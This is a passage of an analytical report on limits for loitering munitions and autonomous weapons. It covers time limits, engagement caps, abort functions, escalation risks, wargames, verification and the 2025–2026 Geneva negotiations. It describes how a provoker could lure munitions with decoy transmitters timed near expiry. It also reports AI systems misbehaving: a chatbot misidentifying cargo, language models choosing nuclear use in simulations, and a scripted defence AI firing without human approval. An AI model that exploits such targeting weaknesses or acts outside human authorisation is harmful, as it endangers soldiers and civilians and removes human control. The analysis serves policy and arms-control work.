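A munition's error rate is likely to depend on what it is flying over, so Kish and colleagues let the density of lookalikes vary over the flight. The risk then depends on the total of *r* over time. For example, eight hours over open sea at 0.01 per hour and one hour over a port at 0.37 add up to the same risk as nine hours at 0.05. With 20 munitions, removing the hour over the port would cut the expected number of wrongful attacks from about seven to between one and two, while removing five hours over the sea would leave between six and seven. A single time limit for the whole flight does not distinguish between hours over the sea and hours over the port.

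Designers also influence *r* by setting how closely an object must match the target profile. In one example Kish and colleagues calculated, the setting that gave the best chance of hitting the real target, 54%, also gave a 32% chance of attacking a false one. Limiting the chance of a false attack to 20% reduced the chance of hitting the real target to 48%.

When Kish and colleagues set no limit on false attacks, the best setting became less strict as the flight went on. This makes military sense, because the army loses an unused munition anyway when its search ends. But it means the danger rises towards the end, and a shorter time limit would simply make the setting less strict sooner. When they imposed a low limit on false attacks, the best setting stayed almost constant. Changing it in flight improved the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4%, so an army would lose little by keeping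 it fixed.

### New launches and reusable drones

A cap on one group's attacks does not stop the crew from launching another group. Suppose a crew launches a new group every ten minutes, each capped at two attacks, and takes an hour to discover that the targets are decoys. Six groups could make 12 wrongful attacks without breaking the rule. The provoker can encourage new launches by switching on another transmitter after each strike, so that the radar appears to have survived. To prevent this, the army has to cap total attacks across all groups over a longer period, such as a day.

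*The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) distinguishes autonomous munitions from autonomous platforms and from systems that run whole operations. The distinction matters because the fact that each munition can attack only once does little to limit a larger system that decides how many to launch.

Reusable drones can do more damage. Suppose 20 drones with four missiles each replace the model's 20 single-use munitions. If each drone makes random errors at a rate of 0.05 per hour, an hour's search still produces about one wrongful attack, because a drone rarely makes a second mistake in that time. Under provocation, the number of wrongful attacks rises from almost 20 with the munitions to about 75 with the drones. A drone can also go back for more missiles, and because it can return without firing, an army might send it on patrol before any fighting has started. Scharre thought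 such drones might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours.

Drones that choose a target and drop a bomb on it now exist, at least as prototypes. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did so within boundaries people had drawn on a map. The map restricts where such a drone can attack, but the army also needs to limit how many bombs it can drop before a person checks the results.

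### When one hit is enough

The model gives equal weight to every wrongful attack, but hitting an empty truck does far less harm than hitting a passenger aircraft, a warship or a radar that watches for nuclear missiles. Suppose one in 100 wrongful attacks hits a target as serious as the last three. If targets are random, the chance of at least one such hit is about 18% with 20 wrongful attacks and about 2% with two, so reducing the number of attacks still lowers the risk of severe harm.

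A cap on the number of munitions that can attack helps much less when a provoker chooses the target. Someone who places a transmitter beside a warning radar to draw an attack needs only one munition to respond, and a cap of two allows one more than that. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* warns that autonomous conventional weapons become destabilising when they put nuclear forces or their command systems at risk, or seem to. The number of warheads doesn't measure this danger, because one small munition that disables a warning radar may matter more than twenty that hit trucks.

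The best protection for such targets is to keep munitions out of range of them, with a margin for navigation errors. If the army cannot do that, it can set the engagement cap to zero, so that a person must approve even the first attack. The provoker would then have to deceive that person as well as the munition.

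## Do these limits make a provoked clash less likely to escalate?

A provoked attack leads to war only if someone retaliates. In the border example, C's agents lure one of A's munitions onto a barracks, but B's leaders still have to decide how to respond. Limits on A's munitions cannot determine that response, but they can affect how much time B's leaders have to decide and what they believe about A.

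### How a limit could calm a clash

Suppose A has 20 munitions in the air with a cap of two attacks, and C's transmitter draws both attacks onto the barracks. The explosions then stop, so B's leaders can telephone A and send investigators to examine the debris and search for a transmitter. If another munition arrived every three minutes, they would have to decide how to respond while their soldiers were dying, and waiting would be much harder to justify.

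A little extra time can be enough to catch a mistake. In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review revealed the error, according to CNN reporting summarised in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that the chatbot had worked under direct human supervision. It was therefore the second look that helped. But stopping was easier than it would be for B after an attack, because nobody had fired yet.

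Time limits also help once leaders want to stop fighting. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a Center for a New American Security paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out that nobody can recall an autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link, even after a ceasefire. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought before news reached them that their governments had signed a peace treaty. A munition with a working one-hour limit can break a ceasefire for an hour at most.

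A short attack may also make an accident easier to believe, but it is good evidence of one only if a deliberate attack would probably have lasted longer. Suppose B's leaders at first think A's attack is equally likely to be deliberate or unintended. They expect 90% of unintended attacks to stop after two hits, but only 30% of deliberate ones. If this attack stops after two, the chance that it was deliberate falls from 50% to 25%. But A might have wanted only to fire a warning shot or knock out one radar. If B's leaders therefore expect 80% of deliberate attacks to stop after two hits, the chance falls only to 47%.

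Once the munitions have reached their cap or expired, C also can't prolong the clash with its transmitter, which attracts nothing until A's crew launches or approves more attacks. C could stage another incident with its own weapons, but that would give A and B more chances to discover who was behind it.

### Why a short attack can still start a war

C can choose the best moment and place within A's limits. Its agents might wait until a minister is visiting the barracks, or until B has put its forces on alert.

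Whether a cap helps then depends on how B reacts to each hit. As an invented example, if each hit on an empty truck independently has a 5% chance of making B retaliate, 20 hits lead to retaliation 64% of the time and two hits about 10% of the time. If each hit instead kills enough soldiers to raise that chance to 50%, a cap of two hits still leaves a 75% chance of retaliation. A provoker has a strong incentive to look for targets where each hit would kill that many soldiers.

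A brief attack can also look like the start of a larger one. Two munitions that destroy an air-defence radar open a gap that bombers could fly through. B's leaders may feel they have to act before A uses it, and the lack of further strikes would do little to reassure them.

People on the spot can sometimes keep a provoked clash from escalating. Horowitz and Scharre note that a soldier can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. A soldier might wonder why a radar had suddenly appeared beside a quiet barracks, but a munition would attack it just as readily with a timer as without one.

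The limits on A's munitions also do not apply to B's. If B has weapons that fire back automatically, the exchange could continue after A's munitions reach their cap. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could declare a "shoot-second posture", under which their autonomous systems fire only when fired upon. This could work well between two states that both want to avoid a fight. It is riskier when a provoker is present, because C could fire one shot from a hiding place and cause B's weapons to fire on A.

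### What the wargames and experiments tested

The evidence is mostly about speed, autonomy or accuracy, so it bears only indirectly on timers, caps and abort functions. RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for its exploratory report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

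This supports the case for a pause, since leaders could use one to catch up with events. But RAND did not report comparing weapons with and without such limits. A wargame like this can show that fast weapons may cause escalation, but not how often they would, and RAND recommended running more games.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, dealt directly with an accident. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president during a simulated crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told them that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had much or little training. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and a misfire had killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams then had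 to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

China's posture affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. The other government's actions after an accident may therefore matter more than the weapon's technical qualities. But the game did not test whether a limit makes an accident more believable. The players were on the side whose weapon had misfired and knew it was an accident, while B's leaders would have to work that out.

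In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing on the Chinese side in a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. His team switched on an AI system that coordinated the defences of Chinese ships but required a final human order before it could fire. The system malfunctioned and killed American personnel without that order. American politicians called for retaliation, and the crisis came close to war. The designers had scripted the malfunction, so the game is not evidence of how likely one is. It does illustrate that requiring human approval may do little to prevent escalation once that safeguard has failed and people are dead.

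Policymakers may also be less ready than the public to expect accidents from machines. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports preregistered survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a randomly assigned Russian threat against countries that helped Estonia. Members of the public thought a nuclear threat more likely to lead to accidental use if Russia had automated the launch, but the members of parliament did not. If that carries over to munitions, A's claim of an accident might persuade B's public more easily than its government. However, the experiments used a hypothetical nuclear threat, and the finding may not apply to a conventional strike that has already killed people.

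Other results give little reason to assume that AI always makes a crisis worse. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used randomized crisis games and found that the balance of AI capabilities was unlikely to affect how much escalation risk players perceived. Games in which language models make the decisions have produced conflicting results. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer 2026) cites a King's College London study in which the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. In a border-dispute game described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson 2026), the AI players at first stayed below the level of war. Neither result is much evidence of whether human leaders would believe that a strike was an accident.

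### Trusting the abort function too much

An abort function can make commanders more willing to launch. Suppose it stops half of all mistaken attacks. If commanders launch twice as often because they have it, they will cause as many mistaken attacks as before. If they wrongly believe it stops 90%, they could launch ten times as often and expect no increase in mistaken attacks, but they would cause five times as many as before.

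*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about autonomous weapons in general. Because these weapons replace soldiers, fewer of the attacker's troops die in an offensive, so it does less political damage to the attacker's leaders. This makes low-intensity conflicts between comparable powers more likely. An attack that seems reversible could tempt leaders in the same way.

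The wargames offer some evidence against this. Teams in the study by Lamparth and colleagues did not choose significantly different rules when told that the weapon was accurate or that its crew was well trained. In the game Keating joined, all the groups required human approval no matter how dangerous the crisis became, despite assurances that the system was reliable.

But these results are weak reassurance. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, a study can reliably detect only differences of roughly 40 percentage points or more in a choice that half the teams make. Players in a conference room also lose nothing by being cautious. In Ukraine, where caution gets soldiers killed, many units have accepted drones that finish an attack without a link to their operator. The players were also judging accuracy and training, and commanders may find an abort function more tempting because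 it seems to let them change their minds.

A sensible precaution is to approve only launches that would be acceptable if the abort order never arrived. This would rule out some useful launches, including those meant only to get a closer look at a possible target. It would also keep the abort function as an extra protection instead of a reason to take more risk.

### Pressure from a munition about to expire

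Suppose a radar switches on in the border strip, and an analyst needs ten minutes to confirm that it belongs to B. An operator whose munition has 40 minutes left can wait for confirmation, but one whose munition has four minutes left must either attack without it or lose the munition and perhaps the target. If C knows roughly when the munition will expire, C can switch on its own transmitter shortly before then, leaving the operator too little time to confirm whose it is.

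An army should not worry much about losing a cheap munition. The stronger pressure to strike comes from the risk of losing a target that may not appear again, especially when no replacement munition is nearby. A could keep replacements in the air, but B would then face armed munitions all day, and the one-hour limit would no longer give it an hour of quiet. A recoverable munition relieves some of this pressure because the operator can bring it home unused.

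Software can create the same pressure to attack before time runs out, even without an operator. Kish and colleagues calculated search settings that became less strict towards the end of a flight unless the calculation tightly limited false attacks. An army could forbid new attacks in the last few minutes of flight on targets that no person has confirmed. It would miss a few real targets, but that seems acceptable in a standoff where neither side has started fighting.

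An expiry time can reduce the pressure on B to act. If B's commanders believe that the munitions over the strip will be gone by four o'clock, they can keep their radars off and wait. If they don't believe it, they have more reason to attack A's launchers first. None of the wargames above is reported to have varied the time left before a weapon expired, so the strength of either effect is unknown.

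### Limits that an opponent cannot see

A munition with a one-hour window and a shared cap of two attacks looks the same from the ground as one with neither. B can estimate its endurance from its size or from a captured example, but the estimate would reflect its nine hours of fuel rather than the one-hour limit in its software. If B prepares for all 20 munitions to attack, it may shoot at them or their launchers to prevent the attacks, and the clash would then grow even if the cap worked perfectly.

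B also has good reason to doubt what A says afterwards, since a state that attacked on purpose could blame its software. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. Pakistan showed restraint over the BrahMos, as Poland did over Przewodów, but no third party had staged those incidents to look deliberate.

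Leaders may not want an opponent to believe in their limits. Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence in their experiments, though it was inconsistent, that automated nuclear threats were more credible or effective than threats that people would carry out. They argue that automation makes it harder for a leader to back down. An abort function restores that option. Players in RAND's wargame also used different autonomy settings to signal resolve. A government that announces it can stop its munitions at any time may reassure its opponent, but it also makes its threat to use them less frightening.

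### Declaring the limits

Governments could describe the limits on their munitions before a crisis. Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", partly modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and arranged regular consultations. Their agreement could include notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. They offered it as an idea for further study, and Horowitz returned to it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026).

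Other states can watch for violations of rules about behaviour without reading any code. B could use radar to check whether A's munitions leave the strip when A has said they will. Geographic limits are easier to check than attack caps, because B can see a munition cross a line but not whether it has an unused permission to attack. But governments find it hardest to agree on such lines in disputed territory, where accepting a restriction could look like giving up a claim.

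A could declare its limits without revealing its plans. For example, it could announce that none of its munitions will search for longer than an hour and that no group will make more than two attacks without new human approval. Keeping the times and places secret would give C less help in choosing when to act.

If B believed this announcement, it could treat two hits as a possible accident and a third as a sign that someone in A's command had approved it. That would make restraint easier to recognise but also make one kind of malfunction more dangerous. If jamming split the group in two and each half made two attacks, B would conclude that A had approved the last two.

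Horowitz and Scharre also considered markings, such as lights or radio broadcasts, that show how autonomous a system is. These would suit a patrol boat better than a munition that relies on surprise. A state might also mark its systems falsely, and an opponent that trusts a marking but misunderstands it could be worse off than if there were no marking.

Earlier agreements have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. Agreements between India and China did not prevent their border clashes in 2020, but they probably reduced deaths, because both sides generally avoided using firearms. Limits on munitions might similarly keep a clash small without preventing it.

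A state can adopt these limits without its opponent's agreement. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop game in which experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and vessels even if China refused or cheated. Those rules were meant to avoid collisions and escalation and did not limit munitions. But a cap on A's munitions would also reduce the number of B's soldiers they could kill, whether or not B believed the cap existed.

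### What verification would need

A could invite B's officers to watch a test of 50 munitions. If all 50 stopped searching on time, the officers could be 95% confident, by the same calculation as for abort tests, that the limit fails less than 6% of the time under those conditions. But they would not know whether A would load the same software in a crisis. A small battery is more convincing, because inspectors can measure it and A cannot enlarge it with a software update. However, it does not limit how many munitions attack.

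To check a software limit after an incident, B would need a record that A could not have rewritten. Before launch, A could give a neutral country a digital fingerprint of the mission settings, a short code computed from the settings that would be different if anyone changed them. After an attack, A would release the settings, and B could check that they matched the code. A match would show that A had written down a cap of two before the attack, but not that the munitions had used those settings.

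For that, each munition would need a tamper-resistant chip that signs a record of the program it is running. B would have to recover the chip from the wreckage or obtain a record the munition transmitted before impact. B would also have to trust whoever made the chip, and A would have to show an opponent how its munitions recognise targets. Few armies would accept this during a standoff.

Such checks could easily take days, and B's leaders may decide within hours. Until the checks are finished, A's best evidence is probably what B can see it do on radar. A can call B at once, share its flight records and withdraw the munitions still in the air. An abort function would be very useful, even though it came too late to save the barracks, because B could watch the other munitions turn back.

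## What do current rules require of autonomous weapons?

No treaty sets a maximum search time for loitering munitions or expressly requires them to have an abort function. The closest binding rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on protecting people in war. Under this rule, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as hospitals do. The same applies if the attack is likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage.

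### Does the law require an abort function?

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel, Türkiye, India and Iran are not, but customary law also binds them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, concluded in a 2005 study that custom requires each side to do "everything feasible" to call off such an attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty applies only to people who have the authority and practical ability to stop the attack.

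Lawyers disagree about whether attackers must keep the ability to stop an attack after launching a weapon. On a narrow reading of Article 57(2)(b), they need not. Armies have long fired shells and rockets that nobody can call back, and that alone does not make these weapons illegal. On this reading, a commander who learns of a mistake while a shell is in the air does not violate the article, because he cannot stop the shell.

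On a broader reading, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack still binds an army that buys weapons it cannot call off. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons. If two munitions would do a job equally well and only one accepts an abort order, an army attacking near a town arguably has to use that one.

Suppose a commander launches a Harpy that has no datalink and will loiter for nine hours. In the third hour, he learns that the enemy has moved its radar next to a crowded hospital. On the narrow reading, he does nothing wrong by failing to stop the munition, because he can't. But launching a weapon that nobody could stop for nine hours, in a place where the enemy moves its radars, may itself have violated the duty to take precautions. This seems the most convincing way to combine the two rules. The law does not require an abort function on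 every weapon, but an attacker who gives up the ability to intervene has to set tighter limits on time and area before launch.

Ireland has made a similar argument at government experts' talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland said that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates. The United States told the same group that any use of such a weapon is an attack under the law of war. If so, an attacker's duties presumably apply during the hours the weapon spends searching as well as during its dive.

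Article 57 would do little for the soldiers in the border example, because it protects civilians and a barracks is a military target. The strike might violate the UN Charter's ban on using force against another state, but the Charter has no rules on munition design.

### American policy and the Political Declaration

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe, and the department added the geographic area in January 2023. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

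Designers therefore have to build in limits and test them, but commanders choose what those limits are. A nine-hour search over a whole province complies if the commander intended it. The directive says designers should minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it sets no maximum failure rate.

A separate rule covers lost communications. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link, it may finish attacking a target that an authorised operator has already chosen, but it may not select new ones. The Bumblebee's attack on the building at Borysivka would have been acceptable because an operator had chosen the target. The rule does not restrict fully autonomous weapons in the same way, since they select targets without an operator even when the link works. They only have to stay within their limits on time and area.

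The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress or other governments. The requirements described here come from the 2023 version, which the department had until September 2026 to update.

In February 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of governments have endorsed. The declaration calls for states to have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. It is not legally binding, and Russia and China were not among its first supporters. Its wording fits malfunctions better than provocations, in which the munition behaves as designed.

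### What the Geneva draft proposed in 2025

The experts in Geneva work under the CCW, the treaty that also contains the mine rules. In 2023 the treaty's members asked the experts to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks.

The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came closer than any binding rule to covering all the limits on time and scope. Its section III.7 lists measures that states "should" take:

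- They should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously.
- They should make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- They should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism.
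- They should confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The "and/or" makes the abort function optional. A munition that nobody can stop after launch would satisfy the third measure if it had a working self-destruct mechanism, even one that fired after nine hours. The three mechanisms come from the mine Protocol, but the drafters did not adopt its deadlines or failure rates. It is unclear whether running out of fuel would count as self-deactivation, since a Harpy with an empty tank can still crash with a live warhead.

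The fourth measure had been dropped by July 2026, when the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restoring part of it by limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can change status while a weapon is searching. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but if it is carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the munition strikes, the attack hits civilians. The restriction would make a long search less dangerous, though it would not protect against an imitation radar signal.

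The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. It struggled to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

### The dispute over counting attacks

The experts began their last session on 31 August 2026. On the second day, the chair proposed deleting the draft's limit on the number of engagements. According to the United Nations transcript, he said there was no consensus on whether the group needed it, since the draft already limited the "scale of the operation".

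Czechia, Germany, Italy, Russia, South Korea, Spain and Türkiye supported him. Czechia gave the fullest explanation, saying that a system facing many incoming threats may have to make many engagements in a very short time, so the number alone is a poor indicator of whether its use is lawful. Türkiye said that nobody can sensibly fix a number in advance for coordinated operations with several platforms. Italy argued that the limit would not be an effective form of control and could cause systems to proliferate, perhaps because an army could comply by buying more weapons that each make fewer attacks.

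On the other side, Egypt called the limit one of the few "quantifiable and verifiable safeguards" in the text. Ireland saw it as one of the few concrete constraints on how long a weapon could keep acting on an old decision. Mexico regretted the limit's deletion, and Portugal thought the number of engagements was relevant to how serious a violation is. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that a system capable of unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also listed the limit among the elements to keep.

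Czechia's example is a good reason to treat air defences differently, because the crew of a ship under attack by 30 missiles cannot stop after two shots to ask for permission. It is a weak reason to drop the limit on munitions that search for hours, since their operators have time to ask. A limit on "scale" is also much vaguer than a limit on engagements. A group capped at two engagements has plainly exceeded its limit if it carries out three, whereas an army can always describe an operation as suitably small.

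### Control before launch or throughout the flight

The experts also revisited the dispute over Article 57 in different words. Ireland proposed requiring people to keep the judgement needed to determine that a weapon's effects will be lawful, and the capacity to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". For a loitering munition, that would come close to requiring an abort function. Ireland said the proposal did not require constant direct control, and that existing practice already met the standard.

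Germany supported most of the proposal but wanted to cut the words about the whole operation, because they could imply constant oversight, which it said the law does not require. Without those words, a commander could claim to have given effect to his judgement just by setting a timer before launch. Austria said it could not accept any wording that made a single prior authorisation enough, and wanted the text to refer explicitly to changing circumstances and reassessment.

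Italy and Spain supported the clause on deactivation, and Russia was prepared to accept it as it stood. India said that it may not always be possible to deactivate or neutralize a weapon in time, and suggested wording that would also allow operators to redirect it, for instance to another target.

The United States doubted that the clauses on deactivation and on changes to mission parameters would always be necessary to comply with the law. It preferred a longer list of measures from which each state could choose. American delegates noted that weapons have contained "automated measures of control" for decades, a phrase that fairly describes a timer or a geographic boundary. But automatic measures can only carry out the instructions people gave before launch, and Ireland and Austria worried about what happens when those instructions are out of date.

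### What survived on 4 September

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised report. According to the United Nations transcript, he had removed a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He had also split one of the control measures in two, keeping the second half because many delegations considered it essential. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day.

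Delegations commented on the report at a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Brazil regretted the absence of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and of a clear ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, but said the report contains a baseline of measures for putting human judgement and control into effect.

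The cap on engagements lacked consensus and very probably did not return. General limits on time and area are more likely to have survived. The chair described part of the revised measures as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which had already asked states to limit target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It is harder to infer from the delegates' speeches whether the deactivation clause survived.

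The rule that a weapon may not change its own mission parameters seems to have been dropped from the report in the last hours before its adoption. Shortly before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still recording its interpretation that a clause on such parameters did not rule out autonomous self-protection and navigation within limits that a person had authorised. A week later, France listed restrictions on changes to mission parameters among the elements missing from the report. Without such a rule, a munition could in principle extend its own search window if its software calculated that a target was likely to appear.

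Paragraph 25 of the report describes the weapons it covers as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a person operating it. Because the description is based on what the weapon can do, it should cover a munition with an autonomous mode even if its crew approves every strike.

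As EJIL: Talk! points out, the parts of such a combination may change from one attack to the next, since any of several networked sensors could supply the data. This makes limits harder to apply. If 20 munitions and their sensors count as one system, a cap of two attacks per system allows two in total, but if each munition is a separate system, the same cap allows one attack from each, or 20 in total.

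The description excludes weapons whose users have determined the specific target or group of targets. The chair explained that a particular formation counts as a specific group, but a class of objects does not. A drone that finishes its attack by terminal guidance therefore probably falls outside the report, even if its operator cannot stop it after noticing a mistake.

### The Review Conference and the main positions

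The adopted elements are not legally binding. The experts recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse them and decide by consensus how to continue. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Of these, 66 were among the CCW's 128 members, a bare majority, which was not enough under the consensus rule. The conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, continued the work without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

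Austria had argued beforehand that another mandate for discussion would not solve any of the outstanding issues. It wanted a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". The ICRC thought the July draft was already sufficient for negotiating a treaty in 2027, and said the draft's control measures must keep their level of detail.

Russia did not see "any convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons, which it said could have significant humanitarian advantages. It agrees that people must control these weapons but wants each state to choose how. On this view, a government may set a nine-hour time limit or none at all, as long as it judges the attack lawful.

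Türkiye shares part of this position. It does not object to human control as a policy, but it denies that customary law separately requires it. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations, and said that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. Türkiye also wants weapons to retain enough autonomy to navigate, defend themselves and complete their missions when an enemy jams their communications, which is also when an abort order is least likely to reach them.

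The United States left more room for future rules. It welcomed the agreement on control and human judgement but treats both as ways of complying with existing law and does not want them to become separate legal standards. It called for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. The subgroups could be the right place to work out figures for time limits and failure rates, if governments wanted such figures.

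### How these clauses compare with the mine standard

| Rule | Legal force | Limit on time | Stopping the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(b) | Binding on parties, with a similar customary duty | None | Duty to call off an attack once a problem becomes apparent |
| US directive, 2023 | Internal policy | Set by the commander and operator | End the engagement or get operator input outside the limits |
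| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not binding | None | Ability to disengage or deactivate |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Not binding | Yes, but without a figure | Timely deactivation and/or an expiry mechanism |
| Amended Protocol II, scattered anti-personnel mines | Binding on parties | 30 days, with a backup limit at 120 | Self-destruction and self-deactivation |

Only the mine standard sets numerical limits on both time and failures. An investigator can prove a violation by counting the mines that failed to self-destruct on time, without having to prove what the commander intended. If a loitering munition attacks in its sixth hour, an investigator applying the general clauses would have to decide whether six hours was reasonable in that place, while knowing far less about the army's reasons than the army does.

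The mine standard was easier to write because a mine does not travel, so the standard only had to specify when the mine would stop working. A rule for loitering munitions would also have to specify where they may be.

### What a numerical rule would have to specify

Negotiators would first have to decide when a time limit starts. If it starts at launch, a drone that needs six hours to reach its target would need a limit of more than six hours, which would also allow a munition launched nearby to search for most of the day. If it starts when the munition begins searching, it might never start for a stray drone that doesn't reach its search area. A workable rule would need one limit for the whole flight and a shorter one for the search. A person with current information could restart the shorter limit by giving new approval.

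The rule would also have to specify whether a munition must break off a dive at the deadline, where it must go next, and how soon its warhead must become harmless after it lands or crashes. Each step can fail separately, so a single reliability figure would not be enough.

Suppose a treaty allows a one-hour search and requires that no more than 1% of munitions can still attack afterwards. At that limit, ten of every 1,000 munitions that find no target keep searching. With nine hours of fuel and almost no transit time, each of the ten can search for another eight hours. Together they add 80 hours to the 1,000 hours of permitted searching, so the overrun is about 7% of total search time, compared with almost a third for failed timers under the mine standard.

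If the design allowed crews to load only two hours of fuel, the overrun would fall from 80 munition-hours to ten. A treaty could therefore limit how much longer a munition can fly than it is allowed to search.

A 1% limit on failures would mean little without specified test conditions. Testers would have to cut the radio link, disrupt satellite navigation, use the same software version as the crews, and report a confidence level. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than 1% takes about 300 flights without a failure. A rule limiting the area would need a margin for navigation errors and an instruction for munitions that can no longer determine their position. A cap on attacks would have to apply to the total number of warheads in all the groups an army launches in a given period.

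A required success rate for abort orders would make less sense, because the rate depends on how strongly an enemy jams the link. It would be better to specify how late in a dive the munition must still obey an abort order it receives, and what it must do when the link has been silent for a given time.

### The case for and against figures

Numerical limits would stop governments from claiming that almost any design complies. Without them, "timely" deactivation could mean within ten seconds or within a day, and a limit on duration could be longer than the munition can fly. Numerical limits would also let buyers compare products by the same standard and give manufacturers a reason to publish what their munitions do at the end of a search, which IAI's brochures leave out. Governments that disagree about autonomy have accepted such limits before. China, Russia and the United States are all bound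 by the mine standard, and American interim policy applies that standard's 30-day limit even to anti-vehicle mines.

The main objection is that no single time limit suits both the open sea and a city. Separate limits would help, but a front line can run through both fields and villages, and an army would have a strong incentive to classify a mixed area as open country. A legal maximum can also become the normal setting. If the treaty allows an hour, a commander who needs ten minutes may not bother to set a shorter limit.

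An enemy would also know from a published limit how long to keep its radars off, unless armies randomly chose shorter settings. Russia and Ukraine would probably worry more about jamming making their attacks fail. Neither is likely to accept a strict rule during the war unless the other does.

Agreement would be difficult even in peacetime. The talks on anti-vehicle mines failed in 2006 partly because governments could not agree on how long the mines could stay live, and CCW decisions still require consensus. A treaty outside the CCW could set stricter limits, but the armies that use most of these weapons might not join. Singapore warned at the preparatory meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if states with significant capabilities stayed out.

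These objections are much stronger against a universal number of minutes or attacks than against a maximum failure rate. No army benefits from a munition that doesn't keep to the right search time for its mission. A treaty could require commanders to set and record the time, area and number of attacks before each launch, and set a numerical limit only on how often munitions may exceed those settings. Czechia's ship could then have a high cap on attacks against incoming missiles, while munitions over a disputed border could be limited to two attacks. An investigator could compare the attack with the recorded settings without judging the whole mission. But a commander could still choose nine hours and twenty attacks, and the treaty would not restrict that choice beyond the general duties in Article 57.
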